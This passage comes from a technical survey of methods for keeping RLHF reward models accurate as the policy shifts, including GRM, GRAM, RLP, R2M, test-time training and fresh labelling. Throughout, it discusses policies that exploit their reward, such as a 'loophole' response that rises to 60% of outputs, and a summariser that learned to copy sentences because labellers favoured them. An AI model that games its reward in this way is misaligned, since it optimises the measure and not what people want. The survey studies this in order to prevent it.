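A small example shows how fine-tuning can go wrong. Suppose the correct output is $x_1+x_2$ and the pretrained encoder computes a single feature, $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, with $b_1=b_2=1$, so the feature already equals the correct output. Every labelled example has $x_2=0$. Linear probing learns a head weight $v=1$ and is correct on every input. Fine-tuning starts from $v=0$ and adjusts $v$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ together. The gradient for $b_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, so $b_2$ stays at 1 while $v$ and $b_1$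 grow until $vb_1=1$. With very small training steps, $b_1^2-v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends at $b_1\approx1.27$ and $v\approx0.79$. The model is now correct on the labelled examples, but its output is 21% too small when $x_1=0$, because the head has adapted to a feature that changed only for the kind of input in the training data.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks. It applies when the pretrained features are good, the head starts at random or at zero, and the new data vary in directions absent from the training data. The fine-tuned network then has substantial error on the new data throughout training, so stopping early does not help.

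Across ten tests with real images, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on familiar data and 59.3% on shifted data, compared with 82.9% and 66.2% for linear probing. Fine-tuning did better than linear probing on the two shifted datasets that most resembled the training data. Training the head first and then fine-tuning everything gave the best results, 85.7% and 68.9%. A head that already works needs little adjustment, so the features change less. This method needs no auxiliary objective, so it is a natural alternative to the one proposed for reward models.

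### Why the features matter to a reward head

In a reward model with a separate head, whatever the model learns from one response can reach another only through the features. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how. Let $h(y)$ be the features of response $y$, and hold the encoder fixed. One small training step on a comparison between a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ changes the score of any other response $y$ by

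$$\Delta \hat r(y)=c\,\big\langle h(y),\ h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big\rangle,\qquad c>0$$

The score rises if the features of $y$ align more closely with those of the preferred response than with those of the rejected one. The two responses need not share any words.

Razin and colleagues compared this design with the implicit reward model, which has no reward head. Its score is $\beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$, so a response scores well if training has made the language model more likely to write it. In the implicit model, the change in score during training also depends on which tokens the responses share, and raising the score of one answer can lower that of a paraphrase. In one experiment, both kinds of model learned to prefer a few fixed phrases of agreement to phrases of disagreement. When tested on paraphrases, the models with a separate head were right every time and the implicit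 ones about 2% of the time.

The advantage of a separate head was smaller on ordinary data and limited to changes of wording. After training on general chat, models with a separate head got 66.5% of reworded or translated pairs right, against 60.2% for implicit models. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did better, with 72.0% against 62.1%. A policy can change both its wording and its subject matter during training, so these results do not establish which design is more accurate as the policy changes.

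They do explain why damage to the features would matter. If the encoder stops placing paraphrases close together, the head can no longer generalise. But the same training step that rewards good answers will also raise the reward of a false answer with similar features, as in the earlier example of long, confident responses.

### The Generalizable Reward Model

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, put this remedy into practice. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) has two heads that read the same hidden states, the features computed by the network's final layer. One is the original language-modelling head. The other is a new reward head, which by default has two linear layers with a simple nonlinearity between them. Training minimises

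$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{preference}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

with $\alpha=0.01$ in most experiments. Yang and colleagues tested three versions of the text loss, all computed from the language-modelling head's probabilities $\pi$ for the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$:

- The SFT loss, named after supervised fine-tuning, is $-\log\sigma(\beta\log\pi(y_w))$. It makes the preferred response more likely.
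- The DPO loss, from direct preference optimisation, is the Bradley–Terry loss with the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the score. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.
- The third version is the DPO loss without $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which saves memory because the original model need not be loaded.

The SFT loss behaves much like the standard $-\log\pi(y_w)$, despite its unusual form. Its gradient is always between $\beta/2$ and $\beta$ times the standard one, and close to $\beta$ times for a long response. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the language-modelling task therefore has an effective weight of about 0.001. Yang and colleagues also tried the standard loss at weights of 0.005 and 0.001, and the smaller weight gave better results on five of six measurements.

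### From an adversarial policy to a second head

Yang and colleagues arrived at these losses by imagining a policy that tries to exploit the reward model. They start from

$$\min_{\hat r}\Big\{L_{\text{preference}}(\hat r)+\gamma\max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\Big\}$$

The reward model has to fit the comparisons while leaving the best possible policy little to gain. The inner maximum has the exponential-tilt solution, which we can call $\pi^*$, and its value is $\beta\log Z$ for each prompt. Rearranging the formula for the tilt gives, for every response,

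$$\beta\log Z=\hat r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The left side is the same for every response to a prompt, so the right side can be averaged over any set of responses. Yang and colleagues average over the preferred responses and assume that their mean reward is zero. Without a condition like this, the reward model could reduce the policy's gain just by subtracting a constant from every score. The assumption removes the reward term, and since $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is fixed, minimising the policy's gain means maximising $\log\pi^*(y_w)$, as the standard SFT loss does. The DPO loss comes from rewriting a share of the preference loss in terms of $\pi^*$.

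In the derivation, the reward completely determines $\pi^*$, but GRM replaces $\pi^*$ with the language-modelling head, which has its own weights and is connected to the reward only through shared features. That head can give the preferred responses a high probability while the reward head still overrates a loophole, so a low text loss no longer limits what a policy could gain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they relax this link because computing $Z$ would require summing over the policy's possible responses.

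They also tested a variant that is closer to the original objective. It directly rewards high scores for preferred responses but omits $Z$. This variant changed accuracy on other datasets by at most 1.6 points, sometimes for the worse. However, $Z$ accounts for everything else the policy might write, so the variant did not fairly test the full objective. The case for GRM therefore depends on its experimental results.

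### Accuracy on other datasets

The main experiments used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and preference pairs from the large Unified-Feedback collection. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy, the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs and on two other datasets. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot answers.

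| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Frozen encoder | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary training | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | GRM, DPO loss | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| 400,000 | GRM, SFT loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Frozen encoder | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
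| 40,000 | Ordinary training | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM, DPO loss | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| 40,000 | GRM, SFT loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 8,000 | Frozen encoder | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary training | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |

With 400,000 pairs, the SFT loss adds 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench, but only 1.1 on the original collection. With 40,000 pairs, GRM loses little of its accuracy, and the SFT loss clearly outperforms the DPO loss. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because only the SFT loss comes from the adversarial term. Another possible reason is that the DPO loss trains an implicit reward model on the shared features, which may shift those features towards the surface cues that Razin and colleagues describe.

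Feature distortion explains only part of this pattern. If it were the main problem, a frozen encoder should beat ordinary training on the other datasets, as it did with images, but it did so only on HHH-Alignment with 8,000 pairs. With 40,000 pairs or more, ordinary training won on all three datasets, so the original features evidently needed some adapting. GRM also improved accuracy on the original collection, by nearly 3 points with the two smaller training sets. The text loss may therefore work partly by preventing ordinary overfitting, which would improve the reward for any policy. Training the reward head before the rest of the network would help separate the two explanations, but Yang and colleagues did not include that remedy among their baselines.

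Larger models benefited too. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 pairs improved its score from 68.2 to 78.3 with the SFT loss and a linear reward head on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, which covers chat, safety and reasoning.

These datasets are all out-of-distribution in the sense that their prompts and responses come from sources other than the training data. Like other held-out results, the results on them show better generalisation but do not test policy-induced shift.

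### How much the text loss depends on labels

GRM is only partly self-supervised because its auxiliary losses use preference labels. The SFT loss trains only on preferred responses, and the DPO loss uses the full comparison. Part of the benefit could therefore come from using the same labels twice.

An experiment in the appendix separates these effects. Yang and colleagues trained the language-modelling head on ordinary text from websites, books and scientific papers, which has no preference labels. With 400,000 pairs, this version matched the standard one, scoring 79.2 on HHH-Alignment and 74.3 on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 74.5 and 72.9, achieving half of the standard version's gain on HHH-Alignment and nearly all of it on MT-Bench. Much of the improvement therefore does not depend on labels in the text loss. The remaining gap might come from the labels or, as Yang and colleagues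 suggest, from preference data being more similar to the responses to be scored.

### Optimising against GRM

Yang and colleagues also ran two tests in which a policy optimised the learned reward. They trained reward models of 2 and 7 billion parameters on 20,000 pairs labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The policy was a separate 2-billion-parameter model, so it could not benefit from sharing GRM's features.

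In the first test, each reward model picked the best of up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, a KL divergence of up to about 5 nats. With the ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model, the gold score began to fall beyond about 4 nats. With GRM, it kept rising, and the final gain was about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary model.

The second test used PPO with no KL penalty to train the policy. With the ordinary reward models, the gold score began to fall early while the learned score rose, whereas with GRM both rose. GPT-4o compared the policies on 100 prompts. For the smaller reward model, the policy trained with GRM won 68% of the comparisons and the policy trained with the ordinary reward won 27%. For the larger model, the figures were 73% and 21%.

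Yang and colleagues repeated both tests after flipping 25% of the training labels. Overoptimisation worsened for most methods, but GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and fell little afterwards. However, random flips are easier to resist than a consistent human bias because they give the network no pattern to learn.

These are the most relevant results for anchoring, because the policy's own optimisation produced the shift. As with REED, though, GRM may be a better reward model from the start. Under the formulas of Gao and colleagues, the gold score can peak at a larger KL divergence when the reward model is more accurate, so a gold score that rises throughout a run may not have peaked yet. Measuring the reward model's accuracy on fresh samples during training would help settle this.

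### Tests by other groups

A later replication, *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used the same policy model and gold model, again without a KL penalty. This time, GRM's gold score rose quickly under PPO and then declined. When the reward model picked the best of several responses, the gold score rose slowly and levelled off. GRM still did better than ordinary training, but the decline suggests that it postpones overoptimisation instead of preventing it.

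Zhang and colleagues then trained the reward models on a different preference dataset, so the prompts were unfamiliar too. With the 2-billion-parameter GRM, picking from more responses now lowered the gold score, although PPO still raised it. With a 7-billion-parameter model, neither GRM nor ordinary training showed clear overoptimisation.

They also found GRM sensitive to the weight of the text loss. Across weights from 0.01 to 10, it scored between about 45 and 65 on RewardBench, always below ordinary training. Most of this range is far above what Yang and colleagues recommend, since they had already found 0.1 too high. But 0.01 is their default, and they had reported an improvement with it. A difference in how the two groups wrote the loss could explain the conflict, because the standard SFT loss needs a weight about ten times smaller.

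Zhang and colleagues tested GRM as a rival to their own method, which also trains a second head on shared features, but to predict human ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. During PPO training, the gold score declined with GRM but rose throughout with their method. An auxiliary task that includes human judgement may therefore protect the reward better than one that only preserves text generation, but it requires more labels.

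Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, found that the benefit depends on the model. They added the SFT loss to reward models built on two versions of Llama. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 74.1 to 77.4 on RewardBench and from 76.0 to 79.7 on HHH-Alignment, but the 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 72.8 to 71.2 and from 76.1 to 72.4 on the same benchmarks. A policy trained with PPO on the 8-billion-parameter model with the SFT loss won 5.3% of comparisons with a benchmark's reference answers, barely more than the 4.6% it won before PPO. They give no figure for the same reward model without the SFT loss, so this result does not isolate the loss's effect.

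GRAM goes further in preserving text generation by having no reward head. The model first learns to write pairs of responses to a prompt, without being told which is better. It then learns to compare two responses by generating the letter A or B, and the probability of the letter serves as the reward. Skipping the first stage lowered the RewardBench score by 3.9 points. In the PPO test, the policy trained with GRAM won 12.6% of comparisons, against 8.8% for the policy trained with the most similar model without that stage. The two reward models also differed in a detail of label smoothing, so the first stage may not account for the whole gap.

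The choice of unlabelled text also affected accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained three versions of GRAM to judge summaries, each with 100,000 unlabelled pairs and 5,000 labelled ones. Accuracy was 67.4% when the unlabelled pairs contained no summaries, 71.6% when they were a general mixture that included some, and 74.7% when all of them were summaries. When a changing policy shifts the text a reward model must judge, the closest unlabelled text would be the current policy's own outputs, but neither GRM nor GRAM trains on them.

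## The case for self-supervision on the current policy's outputs

GRM and GRAM tie a reward model to features it learned from a fixed body of text. As the policy trains, its outputs move away from that text in ways nobody can predict. Some researchers therefore argue that the reward model's representation must keep training on the policy's latest unlabelled outputs. The idea comes from computer vision, where researchers have tested it much more thoroughly than in reward modelling.

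### Aligning two domains through a shared task

In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision*, Sun, Tzeng and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on labelled images from a source domain and unlabelled images from a target domain. One head on a shared encoder learns the real task from the source labels, and the others learn tasks whose answers come from the images themselves. These heads predict how far an image was rotated, in multiples of 90 degrees, whether it was flipped upside down, or where in the image a patch was cut from. Each batch for these extra tasks is half source images and half target images.

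Suppose the source photographs show daylight and the target photographs show dusk. A single linear head has to detect rotation in both, so the encoder needs to represent rotation the same way in both. This aligns the two domains along one direction of the feature space, and each further task can align them along another. Linear heads help because a more powerful head could learn a separate rule for each domain.

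Results varied by task. For a classifier trained on one collection of object photographs (STL-10) and tested on another (CIFAR-10), accuracy rose from 56.1% without adaptation to 65.6% with the rotation task and 74.0% with all three. For a classifier trained on house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, the rotation task lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 85.8%. House-number images often include parts of neighbouring digits, and the rotation head learned to rely on those instead of the digit in the middle.

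Sun and colleagues tried tasks that reconstruct pixels, namely adding colour to grey images and removing noise, and found results little better than no adaptation and sometimes worse. They argue that reconstruction requires brightness and other details of appearance, which differ between the domains, so the task pushes the domains apart. Predicting the next token of a policy's outputs may carry a similar risk, since it requires the encoder to record the wording and formatting that distinguish new outputs from old ones.

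The extra task also had to be trained on both domains. On a benchmark where the full method raised accuracy from 44.9% to 98.9%, training the extra task on the target domain alone barely improved on no adaptation. By this reasoning, an auxiliary loss should be applied to both the new policy's outputs and the old outputs that people labelled.

Without target labels, it is hard to know when to stop training. Sun and colleagues monitored the source error and the distance between the two domains' average features. They warn against using that distance as a training loss, citing Goodhart's law (a measurement stops being a good one once it becomes the objective). An encoder with hundreds of thousands of parameters can bring two averages together without making the domains more alike in any useful way, for example by shrinking every feature towards zero. The distance between a reward model's features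 for old and new outputs could therefore serve as a warning sign, but would be a poor training objective.

### Test-time training

The same group at Berkeley then removed the need for target data in advance. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) adapted the encoder to each test image just before classifying it. They trained it for ten steps on the rotation task, using altered copies of the image, and discarded the changes to the encoder after the prediction. In an online version, they trained for one step per image and kept the changes.

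The online version made fewer errors than the earlier alignment method on 13 of 15 kinds of image corruption, although the alignment method had trained on the entire unlabelled test set. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because alignment has to find features that suit both the training and test domains, whereas the online version can forget the training data. When they gradually increased the noise during a test, errors rose for every method, but more slowly for the online version than for a model with fixed weights. This supports the view that a representation should be updated as the data changes.

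They also worked out when an auxiliary step helps. Let $\ell_m$ be the loss on the main task and $\ell_s$ the self-supervised loss. After a small step of size $\eta$ on the self-supervised loss, the main loss is approximately

$$\ell_m(\theta-\eta\nabla\ell_s)\approx\ell_m(\theta)-\eta\,\langle\nabla\ell_m,\nabla\ell_s\rangle$$

The main loss falls if the two gradients have a positive inner product, meaning that training on either task would change the encoder in broadly the same direction. Sun and colleagues proved this for smooth, convex losses. In their neural networks, the inner product correlated at about 0.9 with the improvement in accuracy across 75 sets of corrupted images. Anyone with a few fresh labels for a policy's outputs could run the same check on a reward model before relying on an auxiliary task.

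*Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) later used a reconstruction task for test-time training. The earlier objection to reconstruction may matter less there, because adapting to the test data alone does not require the encoder to align two domains.

*Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to policies that act on camera images. During training, the encoder learns from the reward and from inverse dynamics, one of the tasks that Bayesian REX used. After deployment there is no reward, so only the inverse-dynamics task continues to update the encoder. Performance improved in 31 of 36 environments with changes such as new colours, backgrounds and lighting. The method doesn't stop the features from drifting away from those the policy's action head was trained on, but Hansen and colleagues saw little harm even in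 episodes ten times the normal length. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) continues this work with robots that adapt by reducing their errors in predicting the effects of their actions.

In all of these cases, the outside world changes but the correct answer for a given scene stays the same. New wallpaper, for example, does not change how a robot should walk. But a reward model's inputs shift because the policy is being trained to get high scores, and the new outputs may deserve lower scores than their features suggest.

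### Reward Learning on Policy

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, brought the idea to reward models. They point out that PPO more than doubled the average length of a policy's responses in earlier work, so the reward model ends up scoring text unlike its training data. Their method, RLP, has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on 10,000 comparisons, then train a policy on its scores, as usual.
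2. Sample ten responses from that policy to each of 20,000 unlabelled instructions.
3. Retrain the reward model on the original comparisons together with a label-free signal from the new responses.
4. Train a new policy on the retrained reward, starting again from the reference policy.

The label-free signal comes in two versions. RLP-UML (unsupervised multi-view learning) adds an auxiliary loss on the reward model's representation, and RLP-SPG (synthetic preference generation) adds artificial comparisons between the policy's responses.

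Lang and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models throughout. Judges compared each policy's responses with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on the 805 instructions of the AlpacaFarm benchmark and on two smaller sets. The figures are win rates in percent:

| Policy | AlpacaFarm, simulated judges | AlpacaFarm, human judges | LLMBar | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 | 47.5 | 57.5 |
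| RLP-UML | 49.1 | 56.5 | 48.5 | 61.3 |
| RLP-SPG | 50.2 | 57.4 | 50.5 | 62.5 |

These gains are small compared with the sampling error. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the difference between two independent win rates has a standard error of about 2.5. UML improves the win rate by 2.3 points with simulated judges and 1.4 with human judges, both less than one standard error of the difference. SPG improves it by 3.4 and 2.3 points. All the policies answered the same instructions, which makes the comparison more precise if they tend to win on the same ones. But even with a correlation of 0.5 between their wins, the largest gain is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. This calculation also leaves out variation between training runs.

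Both versions beat PPO in all four columns, which is some evidence of a real effect. But the columns overlap, because AlpacaFarm includes the Vicuna instructions, and the other two sets have only 100 and 80 instructions.

The comparison also has a more basic gap. The PPO results on AlpacaFarm come from the benchmark's original paper, and Lang and colleagues do not report a control policy trained on a reward model that was retrained without the label-free signal. They tried other auxiliary losses in place of the UML loss. One, which makes the representation keep as much information as possible about its input, gave a win rate of 44.4%, lower than PPO. Without the control, it is unclear whether this loss or something else in the second round of training lowered the result.

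### Two responses as two views

The UML loss comes from Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*. They consider two photographs of the same object from different angles. If either photograph is enough to identify the object, then anything visible in only one of them, such as the camera angle, is irrelevant to the label, and the encoder can safely discard it. They call this condition mutual redundancy:

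$$I(y;v_1\mid v_2)=I(y;v_2\mid v_1)=0$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the views, $y$ is the label, and $I$ is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. In words, someone who has seen one view learns nothing more about the label from the other.

Lang and colleagues use an instruction with one of the policy's responses as the first view, and the same instruction with another response as the second. The encoder produces a probability distribution over representations for each view, and the loss is

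$$L_{\mathrm{UML}}=-I(z_1;z_2)+D_{\mathrm{SKL}}\big(p(z\mid v_1)\,\|\,p(z\mid v_2)\big)$$

The first term encourages the representations $z_1$ and $z_2$ to share information. The second, a KL divergence averaged over both directions, penalises any difference between the two distributions.

Mutual redundancy does not hold when the label is response quality. Reading one answer to a question does not tell you whether a different answer is correct. The policy samples the two responses independently, so the only thing they reliably have in common is the instruction. An encoder trained on this loss alone would keep information about the instruction and discard whatever is specific to each response. But the preference loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same instruction, so anything determined by the instruction alone cancels out. A reward head using only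 these features would give each response in a pair a 50% probability of being preferred.

The two losses therefore pull in opposite directions. Suppose the distributions for two responses are Gaussians with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The second term of the UML loss is then

$$D_{\mathrm{SKL}}=\frac{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A linear reward head with weights $w$ applied to these means can produce a score difference of at most $\|w\|\,\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|$. Separating the two responses' scores by $m$ therefore incurs a penalty of at least $m^2/(2\sigma^2\|w\|^2)$. The penalty pulls the means together, which opposes the preference loss.

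Training can soften this conflict by increasing $w$, so that a small difference in features produces a large difference in score. Lang and colleagues also compute $z$ with small networks on top of the transformer's final layer. If the reward head uses the final layer directly, those networks can discard differences between responses that the layer keeps. The auxiliary loss would then do less damage, but it would also constrain the reward less.

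The choice of data makes the problem worse. The preference loss trains on comparisons from before the policy changed, while the UML loss trains only on the new policy's outputs. Training therefore favours an encoder that preserves differences between old responses and blurs those between new ones, which it now has to judge. If someone labelled a pair of new responses, the preference gradient would usually push their features apart, while the KL term would pull them together. Test-time training worked because the gradients of the main and auxiliary losses agreed. The UML loss also can't align new responses with old ones, because it runs only on the new ones. In the vision experiments, running the auxiliary loss only on the target data barely helped.

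If UML does help, it may be because blurring the new responses shrinks the differences between their scores. In the formula for the exponential tilt, halving every score difference has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the retrained reward might keep the policy closer to its starting point. Running ordinary PPO with a stronger KL penalty would test this explanation. Lang and colleagues argue instead that UML helps by removing superficial information, but a version of the loss without the KL term still reached 48.1%, only 1 point below the full loss. They also did not measure the retrained reward model's fresh-sample accuracy.

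Choosing different views could avoid the conflict. Federici and colleagues show that two altered copies of an input satisfy mutual redundancy if the alterations don't change the label. For a reward model, the views could be two paraphrases of the same response, provided that people would judge them equally good. A loss based on these views could be used to train the reward model on the policy's latest outputs while preserving the differences between responses.

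### Synthetic preferences from agreement

RLP-SPG avoids this problem by generating comparisons instead of constraining the representation. A separate language model groups the ten responses to an instruction by meaning. If the largest group contains at least half of the responses, RLP-SPG uses the one that the existing reward model scores highest in that group as the preferred response, and picks the rejected response at random from the other groups. The assumption is that an answer the policy gives often is more likely to be right. This suits factual questions, such as why the sky is blue, better than open-ended requests, such as to describe one's day. The threshold tends to exclude open-ended requests.

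The resulting labels agreed with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator 59% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Asking the existing reward model to rank two responses gave 56%, and asking the policy gave 52%. The preferred responses averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449. PPO had already made the policy's responses longer, so the new labels may have strengthened a tendency that the reward model should have been correcting. If the judges in the evaluation also favoured long responses, the higher win rates would not show that the reward had improved.

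Agreement is least reliable when a policy has learned to exploit the reward. In the loophole example, optimisation raised the loophole's share of responses from 1% to 60%. If those responses had similar meanings, they would often form the largest group, and SPG would label them as preferred, creating a feedback loop.

### Feeding the policy's hidden states to the reward model

RLP retrains the reward model once. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes R2M, which updates the reward model after every policy update. R2M also gives the reward model the policy's own hidden states for each response. An attention layer extracts relevant information from these states and mixes it with the reward model's original features to form the reward head's input. The weight on the policy's states starts at zero and rises to 30% or 40% during training.

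After each policy update, R2M treats the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. It trains on these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. A second loss, with a weight of 0.3, encourages larger differences between the scores, because late in training the reward model often gives all responses to a prompt nearly the same score. Only the attention layer and the reward head change, while the underlying language model stays frozen.

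The experiments used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with other responses to the same prompt. The dialogue policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and its win rates are corrected for length. The summarisation policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Reward used in training | Dialogue win rate (%) | Summarisation win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
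| Frozen reward model | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Self-labelled pairs, without hidden states | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| Hidden states, without updating the reward | 24.4 | 50.6 |
| R2M | 34.5 | 81.6 |

R2M's gains were larger than RLP's, and its dialogue responses were slightly shorter than those of the policy trained on the frozen reward. The middle rows show that neither component is reliable alone. Training on self-labelled pairs without the hidden states helped in dialogue but lowered the summarisation result by more than 8 points.

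However, R2M lacks the kind of self-supervised task that anchoring requires. The reward model takes the hidden states as input but is not trained to predict them. The comparisons come from the reward model's own scores, so this is self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The second loss needs no human labels either, but it only makes the scores more decisive. R2M is evidence that updating a reward during policy training can help, but it does not show that an auxiliary objective can keep the reward valid.

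The self-labelled pairs contain no new judgement, so the useful information probably comes from the hidden states. The policy is a capable language model, and its features may capture aspects of quality that the reward model misses. In that case, R2M would work partly like an ensemble of two models, even if the hidden states did not keep up with the policy. Feeding in states from the starting policy throughout training would test whether the states need to be current. The reported controls do not test this, because they replaced the states with noise or left the new layer untrained.

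R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. These pairs came from the UltraFeedback dataset, not from the trained policies, so the results do not measure accuracy on fresh samples. The theoretical argument for R2M limits the reward's error to the sum of two terms, one for misaligned features and one for the distribution shift caused by the policy. Adding hidden states reduces only the first term, so the argument doesn't show that R2M reduces the error from that shift either.

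*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also updates a reward-side model at every iteration to keep up with a changing policy. It recalibrates this model on one part of the data, then uses it to score the rest. Because the method uses written human feedback, it is further evidence for frequent updates but not for label-free ones.

### Following many small shifts

The best theoretical argument for following the policy is that small shifts are easier to handle than large ones. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied a classifier that labels new data with its own predictions and then retrains on those labels. In one test, the classifier predicted students' gender from American high-school portraits. After training on photographs from 1905 to 1935, it was 98% accurate on that period but only 75% accurate on photographs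 from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised this to 77%, while self-training on the intervening years in order raised it to 84%. The difference was much larger for handwritten digits rotated by gradually increasing angles, where direct self-training reached 33% and gradual self-training reached 88%.

Suppose a classifier separates two groups of points with a gap on either side of its boundary. If every point moves by less than that gap, the old classifier still labels all of them correctly. Retraining on those labels moves the boundary and restores the gap, and the process can repeat. A single large move could put some points across the old boundary, and self-training would then learn the wrong labels.

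Kumar and colleagues proved a limit on the error for linear classifiers under four main conditions:

- At every stage, some classifier of the permitted kind separates the two classes well. It can be a different classifier each time.
- Within each class, every point moves only a short distance between stages.
- The proportion of each class stays the same.
- The first classifier is already accurate.

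With unlimited data and perfectly separable classes, a classifier that starts without error remains error-free. Otherwise, the upper bound on the loss at least doubles at each stage, and Kumar and colleagues give examples in which the loss itself doubles. An initial loss of 1% could therefore exceed 50% after six stages. Self-training also needs regularisation, which stops the classifier from fitting its own labels without moving its boundary. In a separate comparison, accuracy on the rotated digits was 84% with regularisation and 46% without it.

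The first condition suits a changing policy in one respect, since it allows the correct mapping from features to score to change over time. A fixed reward head cannot adapt to that change. The features must also contain enough information at every stage, and features that record only length and confident tone would not be enough.

Language-model policies don't fit the second condition well. Training under a KL penalty changes how often each response appears, but not the responses themselves. In the loophole example, a series of small updates could raise the loophole's share from 1% to 2%, then 4%, and eventually 60%. Each step is small in KL divergence, yet no intermediate responses appear between the ordinary ones and the loophole. A reward model that overrates the loophole at the start would give it the same wrong label at every stage.

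Kumar and colleagues tested this kind of change by gradually replacing upright digits with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, rather than rotating the images gradually. Self-training through the stages reached 33.5% accuracy, about the same as the 33.0% from adapting directly to the final set. A small KL divergence between successive policies is therefore not enough for the argument to work.

The third condition is easy to meet with comparisons, because swapping the order of half the pairs puts the preferred output in each position equally often. The fourth is harder. R2M's reward model started with 72.3% accuracy on held-out pairs, an error of about 28%. Doubling that error once raises the limit above 50%, the error rate of random guessing, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful even after one stage.

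The argument applies better to robots. A small change to a walking policy may alter every joint angle slightly, so new movements can stay close to old ones until the robot stumbles or switches to a different gait. A reward model that adapts often enough could follow these gradual changes. REED already trains its encoder on a robot's latest experience, but its reward head learns only from the teacher's labels, so nobody has yet tested gradual self-training of the reward on robots.

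## The case for new labels, reweighting and limits on the policy

Self-supervision can train a reward model on the new policy's outputs, but it doesn't supply people's judgements of them. On the rival view, the lack of those judgements is the whole problem. If a policy starts to give long, confident answers that are mostly wrong, someone has to mark them as wrong. Developers can collect new labels on the policy's current outputs, give more weight to old labels that still apply to those outputs, or keep the policy close to behaviour that people have already judged.

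### Labels from the current policy

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues expected a large shift in their reward model's inputs once the policy had changed. While the policy learned to summarise text, they kept sending its latest summaries to labellers and retrained the reward model 19 times. For comparison, they trained a second policy using a reward model trained only on labelled summaries from the original language model. Both reward models used 60,000 labels, so the comparison tests the choice of summaries to label.

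Labellers preferred the first policy's summaries of Reddit posts 64% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 71%) and its summaries of news articles 65% of the time. On two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, the two sources of labels worked about equally well. Ziegler and colleagues warn that results varied widely between training runs. On Reddit posts, for example, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

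Collecting labels during training was also difficult. A bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training could break the whole run, and by the time anyone identified a careless labeller, some of their labels had already trained the reward model. The labellers also seem to have taken a shortcut by favouring copied sentences, which are usually accurate and easy to check, and the policy learned to copy. Labellers preferred the policy's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. New labels keep a reward model up to date with labellers' choices, but those choices can be wrong.

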